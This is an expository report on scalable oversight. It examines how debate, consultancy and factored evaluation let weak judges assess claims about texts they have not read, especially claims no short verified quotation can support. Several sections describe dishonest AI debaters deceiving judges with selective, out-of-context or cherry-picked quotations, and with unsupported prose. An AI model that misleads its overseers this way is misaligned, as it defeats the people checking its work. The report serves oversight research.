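# Judging claims about a text when no quotation supports them: non-quotable evidence in debate and factored oversight

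## How a judge decides claims about a text it has not read

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot check themselves. The supervisor, here called the judge, may be a person or a weaker model. The material may be a court file of ten thousand pages, or a set of experiments that only a specialist can follow. The system has gone through all of it and the judge has not, yet the judge must rule on the system's claims about it, because a decision depends on the answer or because the ruling will be used as a training signal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for expecting more such cases, which is that the tasks AI systems perform are outgrowing what human evaluators can assess.

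Sometimes the judge should just read the text, or have a language model read it, though the judge then has to trust the reader. In research, giving the debater a text that the judge cannot see is mostly a substitute for giving the debater greater reasoning ability, since it is hard to arrange an experiment with a debater much cleverer than every available judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out a limitation of this substitute: the benefit of debate shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from fetching evidence rather than from better checking. This limitation matters less for claims about texts than it might elsewhere, because most of the work in judging them is fetching evidence.

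### Debate, consultancy and factored evaluation

In debate, two debaters who know the text argue for opposing answers before the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the empirical assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If it holds, a short exchange can replace an enormous argument, because the debaters narrow their dispute to the point on which they really differ, and the judge has to rule only on that.

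In the original game the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Experiments on texts usually assign the sides, which gives an honest debater, arguing for the correct answer, and a dishonest debater, arguing for a wrong one. (The labels describe the assignment. An honest debater can still misread the text, or say something false.)

Debate experiments use consultancy as a comparison. One adviser argues for a single answer, the wrong one half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed it to represent a bad case of ordinary training on human approval, where a model can earn reward for sounding right to people who cannot tell whether it is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warns that making the adviser argue for a wrong answer so often probably makes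 consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues let their adviser defend its own answer instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges gained from debate but not from consultancy, while weaker models gained from debate only in some settings.

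Factored evaluation splits the task of checking an argument into steps and gives each step to a judge who sees only that step. The research organisation Ought tried it on film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert who has read the text writes a claim tree, which consists of a main claim, subclaims meant to support it, and quotations meant to support the subclaims. A second expert adds rebuttals, which are quotations meant to undermine particular steps. One judge looks at the main claim and the subclaims and decides whether the main claim would follow if the subclaims were true. Another judge looks at a single subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals. The main claim passes only if every step passes.

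### Why verified quotations became the standard evidence

In each of these procedures, the judge hears almost everything from someone arguing a case. Irving and colleagues faced this problem from the start. When a question is too big to show the judge, they let the debaters reveal small parts of it, provided the debaters cannot falsify what they reveal. Without such evidence, the debaters could argue indefinitely about something the judge cannot check, such as the result of a hidden coin toss.

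Their own experiment used pictures. Two programs saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and each committed to a claim about which digit it was. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else of the image. The pixels served the same purpose as quotations from a text. Neither program could fake a pixel, but either could choose pixels that might mislead the judge. Shown six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the true answer won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The researchers tested the true answer against all nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded, so the gain is not just an effect of reducing the judge's choices from ten digits to two.

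In the first debate experiment, the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, the places where the image has ink. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule. An honest debater could have refuted a false 8 by showing a blank where an 8 has a stroke, but the rule did not allow debaters to reveal blanks, so some true answers could not be defended with the evidence allowed.

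The textual counterpart of the pixel is the verified quotation, a passage that software has matched word for word against the source. Michael and colleagues used stories averaging 27,700 characters and let each debater write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in a round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a tool to tag every quotation as verified or unverified and told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe a question-answering model called GopherCite. When its quoting mode was on, software restricted its output to strings from the source, so it could not misquote.

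Checking a quotation takes almost no effort, and the result doesn't depend on which debater used it. Quotations are therefore the only part of either speech that a judge can trust equally whether the debater is honest or dishonest.

### What a match leaves open

Software can check that the quoted words occur in the source, but someone has to judge whether they mean what the speaker says they mean. In Menick and colleagues' work on GopherCite, software checked that each quotation was verbatim, and human raters judged whether it supported the answer. Even the raters' judgment can mislead. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters marked the answer as supported.

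*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer arrangement. Code matches each quotation, and then a separate model, the auditor, describes what the quotation establishes without being shown who offered it or what it was supposed to prove. Code admits the finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's.

Models often attach quotations that match the source but don't fully support the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models clinical questions, required a verbatim quotation for each claim, and had a judging model assess each claim given its quotations and the question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached matching quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The highest rate of full support among the fourteen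 models was 78.3%.

Those numbers partly measure how well the model chose its quotations, so they don't show how much quotation cannot do. Most of the missing support was partial, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. The model had quoted the wrong passage or too little, which a stricter judge or a more careful quoter can fix. A claim is harder to judge when no passage can be quoted to support it, even though it is true and anyone who read the whole text would say so.

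### Non-quotable evidence

Suppose an archive holds 60 letters that a woman wrote to her brother, each about 1,500 characters long, and the claim is that most of them are cold towards him. The claim is true, and a careful reader would count 41 cold letters, but no sentence in them says so. Instead, she passes over his news, asks nothing about his children, and eventually signs with just an initial. An honest debater who quotes "Yours, E." proves very little, because many affectionate people sign off that way.

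Non-quotable evidence, then, consists of features of a whole text that make a claim likely although no quotation within the length limit does. Write $t$ for the text, $S$ for the claim and $L$ for the longest quotation the rules allow. The evidence for $S$ is non-quotable at length $L$ if

$$P(S \mid t) \ge 0.9 \quad\text{while}\quad P(S \mid q) < 0.9 \ \text{ for every passage } q \text{ of } t \text{ with length at most } L.$$

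Ought used 0.9 as the threshold for counting a claim as true, but another high figure would also work. If the rules allow $k$ quotations, $q$ becomes any set of up to $k$ passages, each within the limit.

Under this definition, whether something is non-quotable depends on $L$ and $k$, as the letters show. With $L$ at 250 characters, a debater may be unable to show that even one letter is cold, because the coldness comes from the whole page. With $L$ at 1,500, one quotation can contain an entire letter, but that settles only one letter in sixty. To prove "most" by enumeration, the debater needs 31 such quotations, or 46,500 of the archive's 90,000 characters. The judge would then have read more than half the archive, which defeats the purpose of the procedure.

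$P(S \mid q)$ has to be the probability assigned by a judge who knows that an interested party picked the passage. Three cold letters would be decent evidence that most of the letters are cold if they had been drawn at random, but a debater who went looking for them could have found three in an archive with 57 warm ones. A handful of well-chosen quotations therefore supports "some of the letters are cold" but gives little support to "most".

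Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, showed how sharply the accuracy of a debate can depend on the number of items each debater may reveal. In their model the world is a list of features, and the answer to a question is a function of those features. Each debater may reveal $N$ of them to a judge who updates correctly on their values but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without the other's help. If it depends on $N+1$, the worst-case error can be as large as possible. Their starkest example asks whether the number of features with value 1 is odd or even. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge stays at 50% as long as any feature is hidden.

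A claim about the letters' coldness is easier to judge from partial evidence than a claim about parity, because each letter shifts the odds only a little and a missing one rarely reverses the verdict. The sudden drop at $N+1$ is therefore a worst case, and a gradual decline is more likely for claims like the one about the letters. The result still depends on the budget, so "no quotation supports this" is incomplete until someone specifies how long the quotations can be and how many are allowed.

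Before anyone measured the problem, researchers had noted that some claims about a text cannot be supported by quotation. Menick and colleagues listed this among the limits of their method, since some facts follow from a body of text although no short passage states them. Michael and colleagues named knowledge "induced from many examples" as an open problem for debate.

### Two errors and how to count them

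A judge who requires a quotation will reject the true claim about the letters, but one who takes a debater's word for the tone of an archive will eventually accept the same claim about warm letters, where it is false. Every rule of evidence trades one of these errors against the other. Two standard measures distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judge accepts.

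Suppose 100 claims come before the judge, 50 true and 50 false. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Judge | Accepts | Rejects | Leaves undecided | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a quotation | 20 true, 2 false | 30 true, 48 false | none | 91% | 40% |
| Takes a debater's word | 42 true, 18 false | 8 true, 32 false | none | 70% | 84% |
| Demands a quotation, may abstain | 20 true, 2 false | 6 true, 32 false | 24 true, 16 false | 91% | 40% |

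The trusting judge makes fewer mistakes overall, 26 against 32, but accepts nine times as many falsehoods. Elasky and colleagues explain that false acceptances should count for more in training because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Ought also put precision first and raised recall only as far as precision allowed. This priority seems right for a single verdict, but less so when the false rejections all fall on one kind of claim, because training that rewards a model only for claims it can support with quotations would presumably push it away from reporting tone or omission at all.

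Precision also depends on the proportion of claims that are true. If 10 claims are true and 90 are false, and each judge accepts true and false claims at the same rates as before, the trusting judge's precision drops from 70% to about 21%, and the strict judge's drops to about 53%. Experiments that assign one true and one false answer to every question make half the claims true, a proportion that few real streams of claims will match.

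The third judge in the table abstains when the admitted evidence is not enough to decide a claim. Its recall is no better than the strict judge's, but it records 24 true claims as open that would otherwise have been recorded as false, so someone can return to them. It errs on 8 of the 60 claims it does decide. The usual measures of such a judge are its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. GopherCite, a real system, gave up some coverage for accuracy. By declining fewer than a third of the questions in one set, it raised the share of good answers among the rest from 80% to 90%.

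Abstention is easy to overuse. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance only if the debater also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, anyone could win by pleading uncertainty, and the debate would settle nothing. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a judging model with 9 billion parameters got 186 of 300 claims right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got only 156. The larger judges abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. The study also tested for the opposite fault, deciding without evidence, by removing the relevant evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. The judges and the multi-role procedure still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, from memory, but the passages provided did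 not support them.

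## Kinds of claim that quotations fail to support

Ought's experiment with film reviews, which William Saunders and four colleagues published in January 2020, is a good source of examples of individual claims that failed for lack of a quotation. Its experts and judges were all people, and it involved no machine learning, as Owain Evans notes in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). The overall scores are weak and turned out to be less useful than the errors, which the team went through tree by tree. The team also published every claim tree with the judges' explanations.

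### One step per judge

For each trial, the team drew a random film review by the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review, which could be up to 5,000 characters long, and wrote a main claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false, and this judgment served as the correct answer. The same expert then built the claim tree, arguing for the claim even when it was false, and a second expert picked the rebuttals.

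Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotation and up to 200 of rebuttal. Depth 2 was the full claim tree, which had 4.2 steps on average. Each judge was supposed to see only one step of the tree, and the judge of the top step saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal. All the judges gave a probability that the claim or subclaim they were judging was true.

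The team built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The judges gave 2,722 estimates, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

Two settings turn the judges' estimates into a verdict. A percentile determines which estimate to use for each step, and a threshold sets how high that estimate must be for the step to pass. If four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at any threshold above that. Every step must pass, so the weakest step determines the verdict. This rule catches a false claim with one bad step, but it also rejects some true claims. If each sound step had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, an argument with five sound steps would pass only 59% of the time.

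### How far to trust the scores

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. At depth 2, with the settings that worked best, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for a precision of 91% and a recall of 42%. At depth 1, with its own best settings, it accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones. The results at the two depths are too close to tell whether the extra layer helped.

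The team chose these settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. At depth 2 they settled on the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. In effect, a claim passed unless the most sceptical judge of some step put that step below about 23%. It is hard to imagine anyone picking that rule in advance. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which look like more natural choices, precision was 60% and recall 50%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was also 60%, but recall was only 25%. Accepting claims by coin toss would have given a precision of about 49%.

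The sample is also small. The 95% intervals are roughly 24% to 61% for 10 out of 24 and about 1% to 20% for 1 out of 25. Neither interval accounts for the fitting, so the actual uncertainty is larger.

Judges of the same step often disagreed widely, and most steps got an average estimate above 50% even where the expert thought the claim false. The sample of claims may also have been skewed, because the expert who picked a claim also wrote its tree, worked for Ought, and was told to pick claims that suit trees of depth 2. Any skew was probably towards claims that short quotations can support, so true claims picked at random might do worse. In a later comment under Owain Evans's post, Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and reported finding no follow-up experiments.

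### What went wrong in the individual trees

For the error analysis, the team used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, which gave them 12 rejected true claims and 9 accepted false ones to study. This set differs from the errors at the fitted settings, which were 14 rejected true claims and 1 accepted false one. The team could list a tree under several causes.

Indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 rejections. In one review, a paragraph of about 750 characters describes the small humiliations of a decent woman called Ruth: she deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belches smoke at the head of a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence is much evidence of whether the film is good. An expert limited to 200 characters could quote any one of the humiliations,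 but that would show only that it happens in the film.

Indirect evidence is listed as a cause for six of the twelve rejected trees, but that count makes the case for non-quotable evidence look stronger than it is. Five of the six are also listed under another cause, such as an overly specific subclaim or a main claim whose truth was debatable. The experts' own mistakes contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

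In 8 of the 9 false claims that were accepted, part of the problem was that judges didn't notice evidence was missing. In one tree, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasises what the film says about Chinese history, emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban. None of these establishes that the reviewer wanted people to see the political statement, although together they sound conclusive. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could reply only with quotations, when no sentence in the review says "I am not talking about the politics". In seven of the eight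 trees, the team also blamed steps that were too complex, so the judges may have missed the gaps partly because they had too much else to weigh.

A third problem came from quotations that mislead out of context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The tree quoted the reviewer calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film one about "slumming brats". Judges could reasonably take "kids" and "brats" to mean schoolchildren, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Ought describe the pattern in probabilities. For a false claim $S$, a short quotation $q$ and the whole text $t$,

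$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

Sometimes a slightly longer quotation, say 300 characters instead of 200, would have corrected the impression. In the activists' case, the evidence needed to correct it was spread across several remarks in the review, including a mention that a member of the group is a college graduate.

### Two checks before sorting a claim

When no quotation supports a claim, the claim's meaning may simply be unclear, as with the 5 rejected true claims whose truth Ought found ambiguous. Two or three readers can check this by each reading the whole text separately. If they disagree about the claim, longer quotations won't help much, and someone should reword it. Or the debater may have quoted the wrong passage, as models often did with the clinical guidelines described earlier. A second person who knows the text can look for the strongest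 passage within the quotation limit.

How many claims survive both checks depends on the kind of claim. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new books of fiction. These readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries written by language models, and quoted the book where they could. They found nothing to cite on either side for only 107 claims, about 3%. But a reader can find something to cite without it being enough to settle the claim. Language models of the time judged the claims less well when given the readers' quotations than when given passages from a keyword search or the entire book. Many of the quotations evidently meant more to people who knew the story.

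Existing datasets of test claims are a poor guide to how many claims quotations fail to support, because their claims can mostly be checked by finding a matching sentence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had a model explain its verdicts on about 30,000 claims from nine datasets and sorted the reasoning into six patterns. Direct matching was the dominant pattern. Noticing that a document lacks the needed information accounted for less than 1% of cases in one dataset and more than 70% in another. Rao and Callison-Burch also discarded about a fifth of the claims because the model's verdict differed from the official label, which may have removed many of the hard ones.

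Their patterns describe how a verifier reasons when it has the document. When a judge doesn't have it, it is easier to sort claims by what would convince the judge. Five kinds cover the failures above and some related ones: support spread across the text, absence, context that reverses a quotation's meaning, frequency, and verdicts whose parts carry unequal weight.

### Spread-out support

The paragraph about Ruth is a small example, and whole novels provide larger ones. One reader employed by Kim and colleagues said some claims were so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have worked. Another could tell at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but had trouble finding the passage that best proved it, because the theme was mostly implicit. A third wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

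To recognise this kind of support, hide the best passage from a reader of the text and see whether the reader's confidence drops. Support for $S$ is spread out if, for every passage $q$ within the length limit,

$$P(S \mid q) < 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad P(S \mid t \text{ without } q) \ge 0.9.$$

The first condition is necessary because a text may state the same fact in two places. Either statement would suffice as a quotation, but hiding only one would not reduce confidence in the claim. The second condition rules out claims that depend on one crucial passage, which a debater could quote if the limit were a little higher.

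More text settles such a claim, but the amount needed varies widely. One quotation of 750 characters would contain everything about Ruth. A theme that runs through a novel might require dozens of passages, or subclaims that each summarise a part of the book. Ought hoped that deeper trees would make this possible.

Software that checks claims against one passage at a time can also miss evidence spread across several passages. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. If no single passage supports a claim, the checker reads all the passages together before calling the claim baseless. In one worked example, a claim about "priority email support" still had no basis after this second reading. A judge who finds no good quotation for a claim should consider both that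 the evidence may be spread across the text and that the claim may be invented.

### Absence

Some claims are about what a text leaves out. One quotation could refute such an absence claim, but no quotation could establish it. In one model-written summary from the novels study, for example, a mother confronts a character called June about a stolen manuscript. The reader's correction, that the mother never does this, is an absence claim.

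Settling an absence claim takes a list of the places where the missing thing would appear, with a result for each. For the letters described earlier, the claim that the woman never asks about her brother's children becomes sixty yes-or-no questions, one per letter, whose answers someone can check. A general question such as "does she show any interest in his family?" is much easier to get wrong.

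Research on language models supports the use of lists. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error, and measured how often a judging model scored the flawed note below the correct one. Chance is 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was added or altered content, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission. These judges had both documents in full, so quotation limits had nothing to do with it. (The researchers did run them with reasoning switched off, to match the budgets of routine checks.)

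The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A pipeline that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that did both steps, with reasoning switched on, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The best of the eight scoring set-ups had flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Even the single prompt missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions.

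Other studies found the same imbalance. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers. It caught wrongly included items at well above its false-alarm rate, but its detection rate for missing items was indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) even gave models the original text alongside the cut version. On a measure that combines precision and recall, three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding lines inserted into poems but between 30% and 74% at finding lines removed from them. Marking the places where text was missing raised scores considerably, presumably because the model then had something to detect.

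For a judge in a debate, the list is the weak point, because a debater who writes it can leave out the one place that matters. Fox and colleagues knew from the transcript what the note should contain, but most texts have no such source to check against. Searching only the obvious places is also risky. In the clinical notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, often under a different heading. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed verification, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally.

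### Context that reverses a quotation

The "activists" quotations were accurate, but the rest of the review gave them a different meaning. The same happens when a quoted sentence is ironic, or states a view that the author rejects a page later. These cases are dangerous for a judge because a verified passage seems to support the claim outright, whereas in the two kinds of claim above, the evidence looks thin, which at least invites doubt.

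A simple test is to widen the quotation in stages, from 200 characters to 300, then to the paragraph, then to the page, with a fresh judge at each stage. If the judges' estimates fall as the quotation grows, the added context weakens the quotation's support for the claim. The test takes little effort when the correction is nearby, as it sometimes was in Ought's trees. It misses corrections that are far away, so someone who has read the whole text should also say whether the widest version gives the right impression.

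A wider passage settles the matter if the correction is close to the quotation. But when the correction is scattered through the text, as with the group's ages in the activists' review, the opponent needs several short passages and a sentence explaining how they connect. "One is a college graduate" does not by itself show that the group is not a high-school group, but three or four such details do once someone points out that they all bear on age.

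The checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* also allows for this case. Text elsewhere may resolve an apparent contradiction in one passage, so the checker's second stage also rechecks claims for which the first stage found a strong signal. A designer can use the same idea to sort claims. If every short passage leaves judges unsure, the designer can look for support spread across the text. If one short passage convinces judges but a reader of the whole text disagrees, the designer can look for context that reverses what the passage seems to show.

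### Frequency

Words like "most", "usually", "rarely" and "largely" make a claim about proportions, but many claims without such words are about proportions too. Rao and Callison-Burch give "According to customer reviews, the food is subpar" as an example of combining evidence. The model found two complaints, about a horrible meal and a bland broth, and concluded that customers regarded the food as poor. If those were the only complaints in fifty reviews, the conclusion would be wrong even though both quotations were real.

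A claim is about frequency if no single counterexample can refute it and no handful of examples can establish it. For example, one warm letter refutes "all of her letters are cold", but "most of her letters are cold" could still be true.

A full count settles whether most of the letters are cold, and so does a large enough random sample, provided that neither debater draws it. Suppose software draws 20 of the 60 letters and judges read each one in full. If only 30 of the 60 were cold, the claim would be false, and the sample would contain 14 or more cold letters less than 3% of the time. A judge who accepts the claim at 14 or more is therefore fairly safe from accepting a false one. But with 41 cold letters, the true figure in the example, the sample reaches 14 only 54% of the time, and the judge would otherwise have to abstain or draw more letters. Twenty letters are also a third of the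 archive. Sampling saves more reading in larger collections, since a judge would learn nearly as much from 20 letters out of 6,000 as from 20 out of 60.

### Verdicts whose parts carry unequal weight

A study of Czech courts shows how a complete and correct count can still give the wrong answer. Legal scholars call a court formalistic if it sticks to the wording of rules and gives little weight to their purpose or to fairness. For example, a formalistic judge would dismiss an appeal filed one day after a 15-day statutory deadline, even if it was late because the lawyer was in hospital.

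*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) set out to measure formalism in decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. Trained annotators marked each argument as one of eight types. Four of these were classed as formalistic, including reliance on statutory wording and on earlier cases. In pilot work, some decisions dominated by formalistic arguments were not formalistic when an expert judged them whole, so counting the arguments would not have been enough.

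They give three reasons. First, arguments differ in weight, so a single appeal to a legal principle may determine the outcome while a dozen citations of statutes are peripheral. Second, context matters, because a decision that criticises a lower court for excessive formalism may still cite mostly statutory text. Third, some signs of formalism, such as dismissing a case on procedural grounds to avoid its substance or giving hardly any reasons, are not arguments, so a count of arguments misses them. In the final set of 272 decisions, 43 contained no arguments of any type.

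The researchers therefore added a label for each decision as a whole, for which annotators considered how weighty and central the arguments were as well as how many there were. Before the annotators resolved their disagreements, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for this kind of judgment, but they evidently disagreed on many decisions.

Counts still have some use. Koref and colleagues do not report how many decisions went against their count, but over the whole set the frequencies tracked the label closely enough for the team to build a classifier on them. A count is decent evidence about a typical decision, but it is poor evidence when a debater has picked the decision because its count suggests the wrong label.

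Film reviews show the same thing on a smaller scale, since a review's verdict can go against most of its words. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?* (2002), describe reviews that praise the plot and the cast at length but conclude that the film doesn't work. The researchers had two graduate students each write lists of positive and negative words, then classified reviews by counting those words. One student's lists classified 58% of reviews correctly and the other's 64%, on a set where guessing would get half. Much of the low accuracy was due to ties, in which a review used no word from either list. Methods that learned from examples which features matter reached 82.9%.

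A verdict depends on how the parts of a text are weighed if two people could agree on every part and still disagree about the whole. Another sign is that deleting a single paragraph would reverse the verdict while hardly changing the count. The debater should then quote the deciding part and explain why it outranks the rest. The quotation is often easy to find, but the opponent will dispute the explanation, so it needs a standard that the judge already has, such as the annotators' written criteria for formalism. Without such a standard, only someone who has read the whole text can say which part prevails.

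A claim often needs more than one of these tests. "Most of the letters are cold" is about frequency, but whether any one letter is cold depends on evidence spread throughout it, and on absence too, since she asks nothing about his children. If the last letter apologised for all the others, its weight would matter too. It is usually best to split such a claim before anyone looks for evidence, because a sample of letters doesn't show what makes a letter cold.

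### Rebuttals that nobody can quote

So far, the trouble has mostly been with true claims that an honest debater cannot prove. The quotation rule also fails in the other direction, because an honest debater may be unable to quote anything against a false claim. Kim and colleagues examined 205 false claims about the books and found that 50.2% took indirect reasoning to refute. The book contradicted only 36.8% directly. In the accepted false claims at Ought, the rebuttal was typically the part that did not fit into a quotation. The same five kinds apply to rebuttals:

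| Kind | What a dishonest debater can quote | What the honest reply depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out support | One remark that fits the false claim | The combined effect of many pages |
| Absence | Passages that come close to saying it | The fact that no passage says it |
| Reversing context | The misleading sentence | Details scattered over the text |
| Frequency | Several real instances | How many instances point the other way |
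| Unequal weight | A large number of minor parts | Why one part outweighs them |

A stricter quotation rule would therefore not protect a judge from false claims. Requiring more verified text for every step makes a false claim harder to defend only if quotations are harder to find for false claims than for true ones, and in each row of the table the dishonest debater has something to quote.

Ought proposed letting a rebuttal be a claim with its own supporting quotations and rebuttal, but did not test the change. For some false claims, it would add very little work for the judge. In the case of the film banned in China, the honest rebuttal is that none of the four subclaims shows the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. A judge can confirm that by rereading the subclaims, without seeing any more of the review.

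## What quotation rules gain and lose

Quotation rules differ mainly in how they treat statements that no quotation supports. Under a lenient rule, debaters write what they like, software marks which quotations match the text, and the judge decides how much weight to give everything else. Under a strict rule, software throws out any assertion without a matching quotation. The lenient rule has worked fairly well on reading questions that a few short passages can usually answer. In the fact-checking study below, a strict rule lost many correct verdicts and made the remaining ones only slightly more reliable.

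### Free argument beside short quotations

In their 2023 experiment at New York University, Michael and colleagues had people play every part. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories and came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while every reader with unlimited time got them right. The team also left out questions that the untimed readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, since one quotation might have settled them.

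Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. By the end of an average debate, they had seen 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters. The advantage of debate did not come from showing the judge more of the text, since consultants revealed more, 5.8%, and the dishonest ones still deceived the judge 40% of the time.

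The team then read every debate the judge got wrong and tagged the causes, allowing several tags per debate. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%, and the judge had stopped after a single round in 25%. Only 4% had an implicit answer, which would be one debate out of 24, a total that fits the percentages.

That figure is only weak support for quotation rules, because we can learn little from it about non-quotable evidence. With one case in 24, the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21%. The tag also covered only answers that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Someone who has read all sixty letters from the earlier example doesn't need to guess that most of them are cold. The evidence is in the text but too spread out to quote, and the team had no tag for that. A debate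 lost for this reason might have been counted in the 46% tagged as failures to use the evidence well. And because the team tagged only lost debates, we can't tell how many of the debates that judges got right depended on such evidence.

The format also makes the honest debater's task easier, because the judge knows that one of two answers is correct and only has to pick the likelier one. If the quotations make the judge 65% confident in the correct answer, the judge picks it and the result counts as a success. If the same judge had to accept or reject a single claim, 65% would be far below the 90% used in this report's definition of non-quotable evidence, and the judge would have to leave the claim undecided.

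### Verified quotations and persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same collection of questions. With GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of early 2024, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

Their error analysis included a tag that the New York team lacked, for correct answers that are difficult to demonstrate with quotations. It applied to 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, and another tag, for implicit answers, applied to 14%. Judges got 12% of all debates wrong, so about 3% of all debates failed at least partly because the correct answer was hard to support with quotations. This estimate is uncertain because the test used only 47 questions, with about ten debate judgements on each, so two or three questions with hard-to-quote answers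 could account for all of these failures. Far more often, in 67% of the wrong debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have settled the matter.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed by having GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone, so free prose helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. This seems to favour a quotations-only rule for questions like the ones tested, for which good quotations usually exist. But when the answer depends on how several passages fit together, as it did with the ages of the activists in the film review, the honest debater needs a sentence of explanation, which such a rule would forbid.

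*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* gives a less favourable account of the same comparison, suggesting that the accuracy of debates on QuALITY comes mostly from checking quotations rather than from the arguing. It also suggests that people overseeing much stronger AI systems probably won't have an equally convenient tool. Khan and colleagues also concede that their results hold only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a whole alternative story that the judge had no way of detecting.

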